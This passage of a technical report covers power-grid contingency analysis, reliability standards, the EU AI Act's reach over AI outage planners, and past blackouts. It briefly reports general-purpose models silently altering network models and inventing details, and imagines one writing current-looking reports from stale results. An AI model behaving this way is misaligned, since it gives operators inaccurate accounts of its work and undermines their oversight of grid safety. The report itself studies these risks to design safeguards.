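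A single contingency can also involve more than one piece of equipment. If a fault on a line causes breakers to disconnect a transformer as well, the software has to remove both. Some lines also have a remedial action scheme, automatic equipment that responds to a failure, for example by tripping a generator to relieve an overload. When PJM relies on such a scheme, it models the line's failure and the scheme's response as one contingency. Because each scheme has built-in backup, PJM counts a line failure followed by a scheme failure as a double contingency and takes no action in advance against it.

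PJM does not receive live status signals from every scheme. Equipment owners must report when a scheme's status changes, and PJM staff then edit the contingency definition. If an owner forgets to report that a scheme is off, the power flow will solve without error but give the wrong result, because it includes a response from the scheme that will not happen.

### Acting before or after the failure

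Generating 40 MW at C before anything fails is a preventive action, and it costs money for as long as it lasts, even if no line fails. PJM's other preventive measures include switching equipment, cancelling power exchanges, and adjusting phase angle regulators (transformers that shift power from one route to another).

A corrective action happens only after the failure. It is cheaper on most days, but the grid has to withstand the failure until the action takes effect. Short-term ratings make this possible because a line takes time to heat up. According to PJM's operator training, higher currents damage equipment sooner.

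PJM requires actual flows to stay within normal ratings and the flows expected after any single failure to stay within emergency ratings. Suppose each line in the triangle has an emergency rating of 250 MW as well as its normal rating of 200. The original plan, with no generation at C, now passes N-1, since the 240 MW left after the loss of A–C is below 250. But the operator then has to bring the flow down quickly. For equipment with one emergency rating, PJM sets these times:

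| Actual flow exceeds | Time to correct it | Can PJM order load shedding? |
|---|---|---|
| Normal rating | 15 minutes | No |
| Emergency rating | 15 minutes | Yes |
| Load dump rating | 5 minutes | Yes |

The load dump rating is the highest of the three, and equipment should be able to run at that level for at least 15 minutes without tripping. The load on equipment should reach this rating only after several failures, or if PJM's staff were already operating beyond the N-1 limits.

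The plan with no generation at C therefore depends on finding 40 MW there within 15 minutes of the failure. If the operator is counting on a battery and an AI forecast has overstated its charge, the plan can fail even when the contingency analysis is correct about the 240 MW.

Ratings also change with the weather, because cold air lets a line carry more. PJM sets ratings for each 5°F band of air temperature, with separate day and night ratings for most equipment. When PJM and an equipment owner disagree about a rating, they use the lower figure until they agree.

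Voltage has its own limits after a contingency. At 230 kV, PJM's default emergency minimum is 211.6 kV, and the voltage may not drop by more than 8%. If a contingency takes a bus from 240 kV to 215 kV, a program that checks only the final voltage would miss the violation, because 215 kV is above the minimum even though the drop is about 10%.

### Why operators screen first

A grid with N elements has N single contingencies, but the number of combinations of k elements is N! / [k!(N − k)!], as *CHIMERA* (2021) notes. It grows very quickly:

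| Test grid | Elements that can fail | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 buses | 46 | 1,035 | 15,180 |
| 1,354 buses | 1,751 | 1.5 million | 893 million |
| 9,241 buses | 13,797 | 95 million | 438 billion |

Artoisenet and Verstraete timed full AC solutions on the largest of these grids, which imitates the European transmission system. One line outage took an average of 97 milliseconds with pandapower, a widely used open-source program, and 6.8 milliseconds with their own solver. At those speeds, solving all the single-line outages would take about 22 minutes of processor time with pandapower and a minute and a half with their solver. Solving all the pairs would take about three and a half months with pandapower and a week with their solver.

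More detailed studies take longer still. *High-performance computing enabled contingency analysis for modern power networks* (2025) ran an optimal power flow and tested whether small disturbances would die away for each of 57,122 single and double contingencies. This took about five hours on 384 processor cores, or roughly two minutes per case on one core. The study counted the formation of an island as a failure, and about 10% of the cases failed.

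To save time, operators commonly estimate the effect of every contingency with distribution factors and run the AC power flow only on those that seem likely to cause a violation, as *A Spectral Representation of Power Systems* (2021) describes. Once the software has the factors, each estimate takes only one multiplication and one addition per line, and the factors can be reused until the layout of the grid changes.

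Pairs take slightly more work because the two outages affect each other. If lines k and m both fail, some of the flow from k would have moved to m, which is no longer there to take it. The new flow on line l is

> fₗ + [Lₗₖ(fₖ + Lₖₘfₘ) + Lₗₘ(fₘ + Lₘₖfₖ)] / (1 − LₖₘLₘₖ)

where each f is a flow before the failures. Every factor in this formula comes from the single-outage analysis. *Fast Algorithm for N-2 Contingency Problem* (2012) uses this to narrow millions of pairs down to a much shorter list of candidates.

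Faster AC solvers are weakening the case for screening single contingencies. Losing one line changes only a few entries in the large matrix that Newton-Raphson uses, so a solver can invert the base-case matrix once and apply a small correction for each outage. Hunkemöller and colleagues do this on a graphics processor, with times per contingency competitive with those of an 80-core conventional machine. A system operator with enough computing power could solve its whole N-1 list in full every five minutes.

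Screening is still hard to avoid for pairs of outages and for software that compares many plans. If an AI tool considers 1,000 possible dispatch plans for the 9,241-bus grid, each plan needs its own N-1 run. Even with Artoisenet and Verstraete's solver, the 1,000 runs would take about 26 hours of processor time. The tool could instead screen all the plans with distribution factors and run the full AC analysis only on the one it recommends.

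### Where linear screening goes wrong

Distribution factors don't account for reactive power, which also uses some of a line's capacity. PJM's ratings are in megavolt-amperes (MVA), which combine real and reactive power. If a line rated at 200 MVA carries 200 MW of real power and 40 megavars of reactive power, the total is √(200² + 40²), or about 204 MVA. The DC calculation would show the line exactly at its limit when it is actually overloaded.

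Heavily loaded lines also consume reactive power, roughly in proportion to the square of the current. When the triangle loses A–C, the flow through B rises from 80 to 240 MW. This triples the current, so those lines consume about nine times as much reactive power. If nearby generators and capacitors cannot supply it, the voltage at C falls, which the DC calculation does not show.

A full AC solution can also miss the problem if it assumes that generators have unlimited reactive power. The equations above fix the voltage at each generator bus, and the solver gives the generator whatever reactive power it needs to hold that voltage. A real generator reaches a limit, after which its voltage falls. Artoisenet and Verstraete's solver does not yet handle these limits, and they turned the limits off in the PowSyBl program for comparison. Their timings are useful, but a safety case for voltage would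 need a solver that includes the limits.

Manoharan (2026), in *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift*, measured how often linear screening misses overloads. Manoharan set the line ratings of three test grids so that each grid was N-1 secure at normal demand, and then increased the demand. On the 1,354-bus grid, a conventional screen sent only 1% of the outages for full AC analysis. Of the outages it skipped as safe, 33.5% would have overloaded a line. The rate across all outages on that grid was 34%, so the screen barely separated dangerous outages from safe ones.

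Adding a 10% safety margin did not help, because most of the missed outages had scores that predicted no overload. A threshold based on past operating data did worse, with overloads in 67% of the skipped cases. The screen worked much better on a 300-bus grid, where fewer outages caused overloads and the scores separated those outages well from the rest.

Manoharan chose the ratings and the stress artificially, so these figures do not estimate how often real control rooms miss overloads. They do show that a screen can perform well on one grid and fail on another, or on the same grid under heavier demand. An AI tool that finds cheaper dispatch plans by running lines closer to their limits could push the grid into the conditions where its screen is least reliable.

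A screen can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to AC effects. Mylonas and colleagues asked language models to find the worst pairs of failures. Qwen3.5 followed an approximate ranking based on outage factors and did no better than random choice. The scoring program ignored voltage as well, so AC effects cannot explain the poor result. One possible reason is that the scores included a penalty for islands, which outage factors cannot handle.

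Manoharan's remedy is to check the screen at every operating point. The software solves a random sample of outages in full and uses the results to decide how many of the others it can skip. If the sample reveals missed overloads, the software solves more cases. The user sets the acceptable rate of overloads among the skipped outages, for example 15% with 90% confidence. On the stressed 1,354-bus grid, this method solved 47% of the outages in full, and 1.1% of the skipped outages would have caused an overload.

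That is far better than 33.5%, but it is still not a full N-1 check. The method left roughly 930 of the grid's approximately 1,750 credible outages unchecked, and about ten of those would have overloaded a line. Manoharan therefore presents the method as a way to control risk and says it does not replace the full calculation where policy requires a check of every credible contingency.

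## What the reliability rules and AI laws require

Neither the binding reliability rules in North America and the European Union nor the EU's AI Act requires a safety case. Under the reliability rules, a system operator must study its plans against contingencies, whether an engineer, a market program or an AI tool wrote the plans. These rules do not mention AI. The AI Act sets duties for high-risk AI systems, but those duties have not taken effect and may not cover outage planners.

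### How NERC standards get their force

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit company, gets its authority in the United States from section 215 of the Federal Power Act. Congress added that section in 2005, two years after a blackout across the north-eastern states and Ontario. The section lets the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) certify one organisation to write mandatory reliability standards, and FERC chose NERC in 2006. NERC drafts a standard, the industry votes on it, and NERC's board adopts it. FERC then approves the standard or sends it back.

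NERC, six regional bodies and FERC can enforce the reliability standards, and penalties can exceed $1 million per violation per day. *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, which NERC sent to the Department of Energy in April 2024, reports more than 1,800 registered companies and over 100 standards. Canadian provinces adopt the standards under their own laws, and IESO's *Standards Roadmap Milestone July 2026* (2026) lists separate enforcement dates for Ontario.

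Companies register by function. Besides reliability coordinators, registered companies include transmission operators, which each run part of the grid, and balancing authorities, which match generation to demand. Writing software for these companies is not a registered function. If a vendor's AI recommends an outage that breaks a limit and the system operator goes ahead with it, the system operator is responsible for the violation.

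### Studies, limits and outages

These are the main standards for plans and the people who carry them out. The last number in each name is the version.

| Duty | US standards in force in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Next-day study | TOP-002-5, IRO-008-3 |
| Real-time Assessment | TOP-001-6, IRO-008-3 |
| Operating limits | FAC-011-4, FAC-014-3, TOP-001-6 |
| Outage coordination | IRO-017-1 |
| Data and analysis quality | TOP-003-7, IRO-010-5, TOP-010-1(i), IRO-018-1(i) |
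| Certification and training | PER-003-2, PER-005-2 |

The reliability standards change often. TOP-003-7 becomes enforceable on 1 October 2026 and its successor in April 2029, according to *Standards Update*, a list from the Texas regional body (Coyne, 2026). The version after that, TOP-003-9, passed an industry ballot in August 2026 together with FAC-011-5, according to ERCOT's *IBRWG Update* (2026).

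TOP-002-5 requires each transmission operator to have an Operational Planning Analysis, a study of whether the next day's planned operations would exceed any operating limit. If they would, the transmission operator also needs an operating plan to deal with the problem. IRO-008-3 gives reliability coordinators a similar duty for their wider areas, and RC West's 24 hourly cases are one way to meet it. NERC's glossary lists what the study must reflect, including forecast demand, known outages and equipment ratings. It allows a third party to supply the study and does not prescribe a calculation method. An AI company could therefore run the study, as long as the transmission operator or reliability coordinator could show an auditor that it covered everything on the list.

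The rules allow less choice over contingencies. FAC-011-4 requires each reliability coordinator to write a method for setting operating limits that includes the loss of any single generator, line or transformer. After such a loss, flows must stay within emergency ratings and voltages within emergency limits, and the failure must not cascade. The standard does not require a full AC power flow for every contingency, so it is unclear whether Manoharan's sampling method, which skips some outages, complies. An operator using it would have to persuade an auditor that it had assessed the outages it skipped.

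NERC's *Transmission Operations* standard, TOP-001-6, requires a Real-time Assessment at least every 30 minutes. The assessment uses real-time data to evaluate the grid's current condition and its condition after a potential contingency. *Documenting Real-time Assessment Internal Controls* (2020), an article from the regional body ReliabilityFirst, calls it a "(human) assessment" of the state estimator and contingency analysis results. TOP-001-6 does not include the word "human" and accepts dated computer logs as evidence, so an automated run might satisfy its wording. However, an operator would be wise to assume that a person has to look at the results, because the regional bodies carry out the audits.

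The 30-minute assessment duty still applies if the software fails. NERC's *TOP-001-3 R13 and IRO-008-2 R4 Real Time Assessments*, guidance written for earlier versions of the standards, gives examples of how to make the assessment without contingency analysis or the whole energy management system. An operator that relies on an AI tool for part of its assessment needs a similar fallback. Under TOP-001-6, it must also tell its reliability coordinator about unplanned failures of 30 minutes or more in its assessment tools, and give control-room staff the authority to approve planned maintenance on those tools. A vendor that could update its model without the control room's approval would undermine that authority.

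Some limits protect a wide area from instability or cascading failure. The operator may exceed one of these only for a set time of at most 30 minutes. For other limits, it must start its operating plan once it finds a violation. If two sources give different limits, it must use the more restrictive one. So if an AI tool calculates that a line can carry more on a cold, windy day, the operator can't adopt the higher figure while the reliability coordinator still has the lower one.

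NERC standard IRO-017-1, *Outage Coordination*, covers outage requests. It requires each reliability coordinator to run a process that assigns roles, sets submission deadlines, defines how to evaluate the effects of outages across its region, and provides a way to resolve conflicts. The coordinator chooses the details, and transmission operators must follow them. For example, CAISO chose its own deadlines and rounds of study, which bind the companies in its reliability area. If an AI planner led a company to skip a study that CAISO's process assigns to it, the company would violate IRO-017-1 even if the outage was harmless.

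### Data and people

The data standards mostly regulate how data is supplied. NERC's *Transmission Operator and Balancing Authority Data and Information Specification and Collection* (TOP-003-7) requires each transmission operator to write down what data it needs for its studies and who must supply it. The specification must include deadlines, a way to correct errors, and any applicable criteria for accuracy and availability. It must also provide for notice when a remedial action scheme is off or degraded. PJM depends on this kind of report when it edits its contingency definitions. Equipment owners must then meet the specification.

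IRO-010-5 does the same for reliability coordinators. A February 2026 notice (Federal Register, 2026) covers NERC's request to replace both standards. Neither standard sets a numerical accuracy target, and a switch position that a company sends on time and in the right format can still be wrong.

TOP-010-1(i) goes further for real-time work by requiring transmission operators to have procedures for judging the quality of their real-time data and of the analysis in their Real-time Assessments, showing staff when the quality is poor, and dealing with the problem. IRO-018-1(i) sets equivalent requirements for reliability coordinators. These two standards come closest to requiring evidence that an AI tool's output is good enough. They would apply to a tool that ranks contingencies in the control room, but not to one that reviews outage requests three weeks ahead.

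PER-003-2 requires the people at real-time desks to hold a NERC certificate. PER-005-2 requires training for them and for support staff who coordinate next-day outages or run the assessments. The support staff do not need a certificate, so the engineer who accepts or rejects an AI's advice on an outage may be uncertified.

NERC's glossary defines an Operating Instruction as a command from operating personnel and excludes discussion of possible options. An AI recommendation therefore has no force under this definition until a person turns it into a command. A power plant that receives the command must then comply unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. The plant's staff could not refuse merely because they distrust the software behind the command.

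### Security rules for AI tools

NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards deal with access to control systems. The main test for whether a computer counts as part of such a system is whether its failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. A tool that summarises next month's outage requests on an office network would usually not meet this test, but it almost certainly would if it could also change the live network model or open a breaker.

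For a tool on the control network of a large control centre, the practical consequences are considerable:

- CIP-004-7 requires background checks, training and authorisation for people with electronic access, which can include a vendor's engineers.
- Under CIP-005-7, the operator has to restrict traffic in and out of the network and be able to cut off a vendor's remote access.
- CIP-010-4 covers changes to installed software. The operator has to authorise and document them, and test that they do not weaken security.
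- CIP-013-2 requires a plan for supply-chain risks when the operator buys the system.

A new version of a model seems to count as a software change under CIP-010-4, although the standard does not mention model weights. The tests it requires are about security, so a retrained model could pass them and still approve more unsafe outages than the version it replaced.

The rules are harder to apply to cloud services. CIP-011-3 lets operators store sensitive system information with outside companies if they protect it, but much of the rest of the CIP family is written for equipment that the operator can identify and inspect. NERC has a project on the risks of third-party cloud services, but according to Coyne, it had only reached the informal comment stage as of August 2026. Operators have no settled rules for letting a cloud-hosted language model act on their control systems.

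In Order No. 919 (Federal Register, 2026), FERC approved 11 revised CIP standards that make it easier to use virtual machines, which are software versions of physical computers. The standards become mandatory on 1 July 2028, and ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter August 2026* (2026) notes that companies may adopt them early.

The revised standards include an exception for systems that are technically unable to meet a requirement. NERC gave the example of a "black box" device with few settings. NERC proposed letting companies decide for themselves when to use the exception, but FERC objected that regulators would learn only through audits how often companies used it. FERC ordered NERC to write clear criteria, require companies to report their use of the exception, and send FERC an annual report with anonymised totals. A vendor's sealed AI appliance might qualify if it could not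 produce the required security logs. A neural network would not qualify just because its recommendations are hard to explain, since the exception is for missing security functions.

### Europe's operating rules

The EU's System Operation Guideline, Regulation (EU) 2017/1485, applies directly in every member state. It covers much of what the NERC standards cover but is more explicit about contingencies. Each transmission system operator must keep a contingency list, simulate every contingency on it, and verify that the grid stays within its security limits afterwards. Operators do this in studies for the year ahead, the day ahead and the same day, and in some cases the week ahead. The studies must account for planned outages.

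This would make Manoharan's method difficult to use as the only check. Even if a DC estimate counts as a simulation, the operator would still have to show that voltages stay within limits, which a DC calculation cannot do.

The N-1 duty does not apply during switching sequences or while the operator is preparing and activating a remedial action. Unless a member state decides otherwise, it also does not apply where a failure has only local consequences. In the triangle with line A–B out for maintenance, the loss of A–C cuts off the customers at C from the generators at A. European rules might allow the maintenance outage if C is a small town and the rest of the grid is unaffected. An AI planner for a European operator would need to determine which consequences count as local, and this depends on national decisions as well as on the power flow.

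Outage coordination follows an annual calendar for equipment that affects more than one operator's area:

1. By 1 August, owners submit availability plans for the following year.
2. By 1 November, operators exchange preliminary plans and look for combinations of outages that would break a security limit.
3. By 1 December, they settle the final plans.

If nobody can resolve a conflict, the operators can mark the equipment as available, which in effect cancels the planned outage. Owners and operators can request changes during the year, and each change needs a new assessment. The regulation also requires training and certification for control-room staff. It dates from 2017 and does not cover AI specifically, and an AI tool's output goes through the same assessments as any other plan.

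### When the AI Act covers electricity

Annex III of the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, classifies AI intended as a safety component in the supply of electricity as high-risk. As adopted in 2024, the Act defines a safety component as a component that performs a safety function, or one whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property.

An AI outage planner might read requests, compare them with past outages and recommend approval or denial. An engineer then decides, and the work cannot begin until a separate power flow study passes.

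There is a good argument that this planner is not a safety component. Recital 55 of the Act describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect its physical integrity, or people and property, but are not necessary for it to function. Its examples are water-pressure monitors and fire-alarm controls in data centres. An outage planner schedules work, while protection relays and power flow studies protect the grid. Any mistake the planner makes has to get past an engineer and a physics calculation before it affects the grid.

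The opposing argument relies on the second half of the definition. A planner that approves the wrong outage could contribute to a blackout, and blackouts endanger people who depend on hospital equipment or electric heating. The word "directly" appears in the recital but not in the definition, and a recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it. A system's classification under the Act also depends on its intended purpose, which includes what the provider writes in its instructions and sales material. A vendor that advertises that its planner catches dangerous outages will struggle to argue that the planner has no safety function.

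A system on the Annex III list can be exempt from the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk of harm. The Act gives narrow procedural tasks and preparatory work for a human assessment as examples. A tool that only finds the relevant procedure for an engineer would probably qualify. The exemption is harder to claim for a tool that recommends approval, because the tool is meant to influence the decision.

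The first reading seems stronger if every recommendation from the planner goes through the full studies. The second becomes stronger if operators give the planner more authority, for instance by studying only the requests it flags. The planner's flags then determine which outages get a physical check, and its mistakes are harder to catch.

If the planner counts as high-risk, its provider has to manage risks throughout the planner's life, control the quality of its training and test data, and keep technical documentation. The planner has to record logs, allow effective human oversight, and reach suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For electricity, the provider assesses its own compliance without an outside certifier. The grid company using the planner has to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the planner, and keep its logs for at least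 six months. A grid company that builds its own planner takes on both sets of duties.

Much of this documentation could serve as evidence in a safety case, but the Act does not require an argument that relying on this planner is safe enough on a particular grid. A provider could document good average accuracy across several countries, and a system operator might still not know how the planner performs when the operator's network model is out of date.

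None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July and postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, including electricity, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law. The amendment changed more than the dates, so an operator should use the amended text to decide whether its planner is covered.

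### Guidance and audits

NERC's 2024 white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations is guidance. Only standards that FERC has approved are mandatory in the US, so an operator can depart from the white paper without committing a violation. But an operator that misses a Real-time Assessment cannot defend itself by showing that it followed the paper.

In its comments to the Department of Energy earlier that year, NERC had been optimistic about AI, suggesting that it could let less experienced operators do the work of senior ones. Its preliminary list of possible uses included maintenance scheduling, dispatch and state estimation. The list is weak evidence that any of these uses is safe. In a footnote, NERC cites a 2016 slide presentation and says it also reviewed some information generated by AI. The comments also do not relax the certification rules, so a junior operator at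 a real-time desk still needs a certificate, however good the software is.

New York's 2026 audit of AI use by utilities could prompt a regulator to act, but it is not a reliability standard either, and it does not change which studies a system operator must run before an outage.

In Great Britain, the energy regulator Ofgem published *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* in 2025. The guidance describes good practice for energy companies on governance, risk and staff competence, and aims for AI use that is safe, secure, fair and environmentally sustainable. It adds no legal duties. The binding requirements come from existing law and licences, including a security standard that sets which failures the transmission grid must withstand. They apply whether or not a plan involves AI.

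## Planned outages and the check before switching

An outage study applies to one version of the grid, with a particular demand forecast and list of other equipment out of service. These may change before a crew starts work, so operators repeat the study closer to the day. Large disturbances occurred in Europe in 2006, the American Southwest in 2011 and Turkey in 2015 after the final checks were missing, used the wrong data or left out something important. None of these cases involved AI, but an AI outage planner could make the same mistakes.

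### A line switched off for a ship

In September 2006 a German shipyard asked E.ON Netz, a system operator in northern Germany, to switch off the double-circuit 380 kV line between Conneforde and Diele so that a cruise ship, the *Norwegian Pearl*, could travel down the river Ems to the sea. E.ON Netz had switched the line off for the same purpose several times before. It planned this outage for 1 a.m. to 5 a.m. on 5 November.

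The early planning was sound, according to the *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006* by UCTE, then the association of continental Europe's system operators. E.ON Netz's study found no N-1 violation, and on 27 October it told its neighbours, RWE TSO in Germany and TenneT in the Netherlands. Both ran their own studies and found their grids heavily loaded but secure. The operators agreed to cut the capacity available for trade from Germany to the Netherlands during the outage, by 350 MW and later by another 159 MW.

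Around noon on 3 November, the shipyard asked to bring the outage forward by three hours, to 10 p.m. on 4 November. E.ON Netz provisionally agreed, but much of the earlier preparation no longer applied:

- E.ON Netz did not tell its neighbours about the new time until 7 p.m. on 4 November.
- The forecast file that it sent to the other continental operators on the evening of 3 November still showed the line in service at 10 p.m. the next day.
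- Under the auction rules, it was too late to reduce trade for the new hours, so the agreed cuts covered only the original ones.

UCTE is inconsistent about what E.ON Netz calculated on 3 November. In its chronology, it mentions a new analysis that found no N-1 violation, but in its chapter on causes it mentions only an "empirical" evaluation. At 9:29 p.m. the following evening, a power flow calculation showed nothing above its limits, and E.ON Netz's staff judged from experience, without an N-1 calculation, that the grid would still meet N-1 with the line out. RWE TSO ran an N-1 study but left out contingencies in E.ON Netz's grid. E.ON Netz opened the line's two circuits at 9:38 and 9:39 p.m.

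This pushed more than 600 MW onto the line from Landesbergen to Wehrendorf, which joins the E.ON Netz and RWE TSO grids. The two companies had set different limits at their own ends of the line:

| | Landesbergen (E.ON Netz) | Wehrendorf (RWE TSO) |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous thermal limit | 2,000 A | 2,000 A |
| Warning | 1,000 A and 2,000 A | 1,795 A |
| Highest accepted current | 2,550 A, for up to an hour | 1,995 A |
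| Automatic trip | 3,000 A | 2,100 A |

According to E.ON Netz's figures, the line could carry 2,550 A for an hour, but the relay at Wehrendorf would disconnect it at 2,100 A. E.ON Netz said its dispatchers did not know the relay's setting. RWE TSO said it had supplied the settings, most recently in 2003, and it mentioned them again by telephone that evening.

Shortly after 10 p.m. the flow on the line rose by another 100 MW. At 10:08 RWE TSO called to ask for urgent action. E.ON Netz's dispatchers decided to connect two busbars inside the Landesbergen substation, expecting this to reduce the current on the line by about 80 A. They were in a hurry and neither simulated the change nor discussed it with RWE TSO. UCTE later simulated it and found that it increased the current by 67 A. The dispatchers connected the busbars at 10:10:11, and the line tripped two seconds later.

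Other lines overloaded and tripped in turn, and within about 20 seconds the continental grid had split into three. The western part was short by about 8,900 MW, and its frequency fell to about 49 hertz. The north-east had a surplus, which drove its frequency up to about 51.4 hertz, while the south-east had a small shortage. Many wind farms and small power plants in the west disconnected as the frequency fell, which worsened the shortage there. Automatic load shedding stopped the fall, but more than 15 million households lost power. Operators reconnected the three areas in 38 minutes and restored normal conditions in less than two hours.

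An N-1 calculation could have revealed the problem. UCTE's investigators took a record of the grid at 9:30 p.m., removed the Conneforde–Diele line and simulated further failures. The loss of either of two other lines would have pushed Landesbergen–Wehrendorf above 2,100 A. The grid therefore violated the N-1 criterion as soon as E.ON Netz opened the circuits, half an hour before anyone connected the busbars. However, the investigators had data for the whole continental grid, and an operator that modelled only its own area might have missed the violation.

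### Eleven minutes in the Southwest

The Southwest blackout of 8 September 2011 began with a mistake during switching. A bank of series capacitors, which lower the effective impedance of a long line, had gone out of service on the 500 kV line between Hassayampa and North Gila in Arizona. The line's operator, Arizona Public Service (APS), sent a technician to isolate the bank. He had a written switching order and had confirmed the steps with the control room. FERC and NERC (2012) found that he then wrote the completion time for step 6 beside step 8 and carried on from step 9, skipping the step that would have routed the line's current around the capacitors. The next switch opened under load, an arc formed, and the line tripped at 3:27 p.m.

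The grid should have survived losing one line, and it had survived losing this one as recently as July. The line was carrying about 1,400 MW, most of which moved to a high-voltage route into San Diego from the north. About 12% went through the 92 kV network of the Imperial Irrigation District (IID), a smaller utility between the two routes. The load on two of IID's transformers at Coachella Valley rose to 130% of their normal rating. IID had set their relays to trip at about 127%, and both transformers tripped within 40 seconds. Further failures shifted more power to the northern route until an automatic scheme disconnected that route. Eleven minutes after the line tripped, about 2.7 million customers had no electricity.

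The day-ahead studies had not prepared operators for this. APS ran no next-day studies and relied on seasonal studies and an annual manual. IID's policy was to run a study every day, but between April and October 2011 it averaged no more than two a week. On the other days, staff put new forecasts into the daily document and referred to an old study. IID's document for 8 September appears to be one of these, because FERC and NERC found that its results did not match the power flow case for that day. A language model could easily make the same mistake by putting today's weather and demand into a well-written report based on last week's results.

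The grid was weaker than IID's study showed because a Mexican power plant of more than 600 MW was out for maintenance. The study used a summer model with the plant running. The plant connects to a substation that IID partly owns, and both CAISO and the reliability coordinator knew about the outage. FERC and NERC simulated an extra 600 MW at that substation and 600 MW less in Arizona. In that simulation, losing the line loaded the Coachella Valley transformers to 111%, well below the level at which they tripped.

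The other affected transmission operators left IID's 92 kV network out of their next-day studies because they concentrated on higher voltages. The reliability coordinator modeled the transformers but had not marked them for monitoring, so it would not have received an alarm even if its study had shown an overload. Its study also used an inaccurate forecast of power exchanges. When it reran the study after the blackout with the actual exchanges, the transformers exceeded their trip point.

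Forty-four minutes before the line tripped, IID had one more chance to prevent the blackout. Its real-time contingency analysis showed that losing one Coachella Valley transformer would push the other past its trip point. The operator was not watching the results, and the alarm made no sound.

APS also misjudged the recall time, which is how long it takes to return equipment to service. It told the reliability coordinator that the line would be back within minutes. But the voltages at the line's two ends were now out of step by more than 60 degrees, the most that a relay at North Gila allowed for reconnection. According to FERC and NERC's simulation, the available generation was not enough to bring the angle down to that limit. The reliability coordinator expected a quick return and gave no orders about the lost line, which came back at 4:51 p.m.

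### Four lines out at once in Turkey

On 31 March 2015, four of the 11 main 400 kV lines between eastern and western Turkey were out of service, three of them because of construction work. All 16 of the grid's series capacitor banks were also out of use. Hydroelectric plants in the east were sending about 4,700 MW west over the remaining lines. One of these lines tripped at 9:36 a.m., and 12 seconds later almost the whole country had lost power.

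The Turkish system operator, TEIAS, had done more checking than E.ON Netz or APS. ENTSO-E's *Report on Blackout in Turkey on 31st March 2015* (2015) found that TEIAS had modelled every hour the day before the blackout, using the planned outages and expected generation, and had found no overloads or voltage problems under N-1. But TEIAS had not studied whether generators in the east and west would stay in step after a failure. Its operations staff also did not know that a relay would disconnect the first line to trip at about 1,820 A, although the line's conductors could carry 2,350 A.

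The blackout resulted from several conditions together, not from any single outage. ENTSO-E calculated that the first line to trip would have stayed in service if one particular line had not been out for construction. The first line would also have stayed in service if all but one of the capacitor banks had been working. On 30 March, when the corridor was just as weak but carried 1,000 MW less, the grid could have lost another line and remained stable. A planner reviewing these outage requests one at a time could have found each reasonable.

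### What an AI outage planner has to check

One of the Genie agents at CAISO compared each new outage request with similar past outages. A planner that did the same in 2006 would have found reassuring precedents, because E.ON Netz had switched off the same line before to let ships pass. But those outages took place with different power flows and different equipment out of service.

The study therefore has to include every overlapping outage, including outages of generators and capacitors, and changes inside substations. A list of lines out of service would not have shown that, on the night of the 2006 disturbance, construction work had split the busbars at another German substation, Borken, and blocked an east–west route through it.

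The check also has to cover every hour of the outage and the changeovers between hours. On 4 November 2006, cross-border trades and power plants changed to new schedules around 10 p.m., which is normal, and this caused most of the final rise in flow on the Landesbergen–Wehrendorf line. In Turkey, operators relied on hourly snapshots during the day while demand was climbing quickly, so the last check before the blackout may have used a snapshot from when the grid was less heavily loaded.

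The planner needs to know neighbouring grids' outages, expected generation and relay settings, and its contingency list has to include failures on their side of the border. If the limits at the two ends of a line differ, the lower one should apply, as with other conflicting limits.

The recall time should include both the time for the crew to clear the line and the time needed to meet the electrical conditions for reconnection. If an operating plan relies on getting a line back in 20 minutes, a power flow should confirm that the angle across the open line will allow it.

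Any change to the time, the grid's layout or the work should suspend the approval until the outage passes a new study. A fixed software rule should enforce this, because the people who accepted the new time in 2006 thought the change was harmless. The study is quick to run. With Artoisenet and Verstraete's solver, ten cases for one night's outage, each testing every single-line failure on a grid the size of Europe's, would take about 15 minutes on one processor. The bigger problem is that late changes can rule out remedies, as happened with the cuts to German–Dutch trade, so the new study must use only measures that are still available.

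A language model can prepare much of this work, but a solver has to calculate whether the grid stays within its limits:

| Check | What a language model can prepare | What needs a solver run |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping outages | Find conflicts between forms and free-text notes | N-1 with all the equipment out together |
| Every hour | Collect forecasts, schedules and start and end times | N-1 for each hour and changeover |
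| Neighbouring grids | Draft notices, request data, flag missing relay settings | N-1 including neighbours' contingencies |
| Recall time | Extract the crew's return time and the steps involved | Voltage angle across the open line, and the redispatch needed to reduce it |
| Any change | List the differences from the approved plan | The full study again |

Researchers have already built tools for some of the preparation. The system in *Grid-Mind* (2026) reads free-text requests to connect new power plants and extracts each plant's location, capacity and type for simulation. Outage requests contain similar information, so the same approach should work for them. However, the AI model might also make changes nobody requested. *PFAgent* (2026) cites evidence that general-purpose models invent technical details and silently alter the network, even when they write code for simple power flows. Ordinary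 software should therefore compare the case the AI model prepares with the operator's network model and stop if it finds an unexplained difference.

AI models may be particularly weak at handling overlapping outages. *PowerBench* (2026) found that several frontier models did reasonably well on tasks about one device but struggled to analyse several together. Many of the failures came after the model had retrieved the evidence it needed. For an outage planner, it would be safer to have a database query list the overlapping outages and a fixed program remove all the affected equipment from the grid model.

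The language model should not choose which contingencies to test either. In *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (2026), four models directed solvers through planning studies, with encouraging results overall. Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished in the fewest rounds but missed a critical contingency. A broader sweep would also have shown that the failure of one line left the optimal power flow with no feasible solution, which can indicate a potential blackout. Newer models may choose better, but an outage planner does not need to rely on that, because a program can run the operator's whole contingency list every time.

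*GridMind* (2025) describes Argonne's assistant, in which a language model plans the study and explains the results, but every figure comes from a solver run and has a record of its source. If IID's daily documents had included such records, a reader could have seen that the results for 8 September came from an earlier study.

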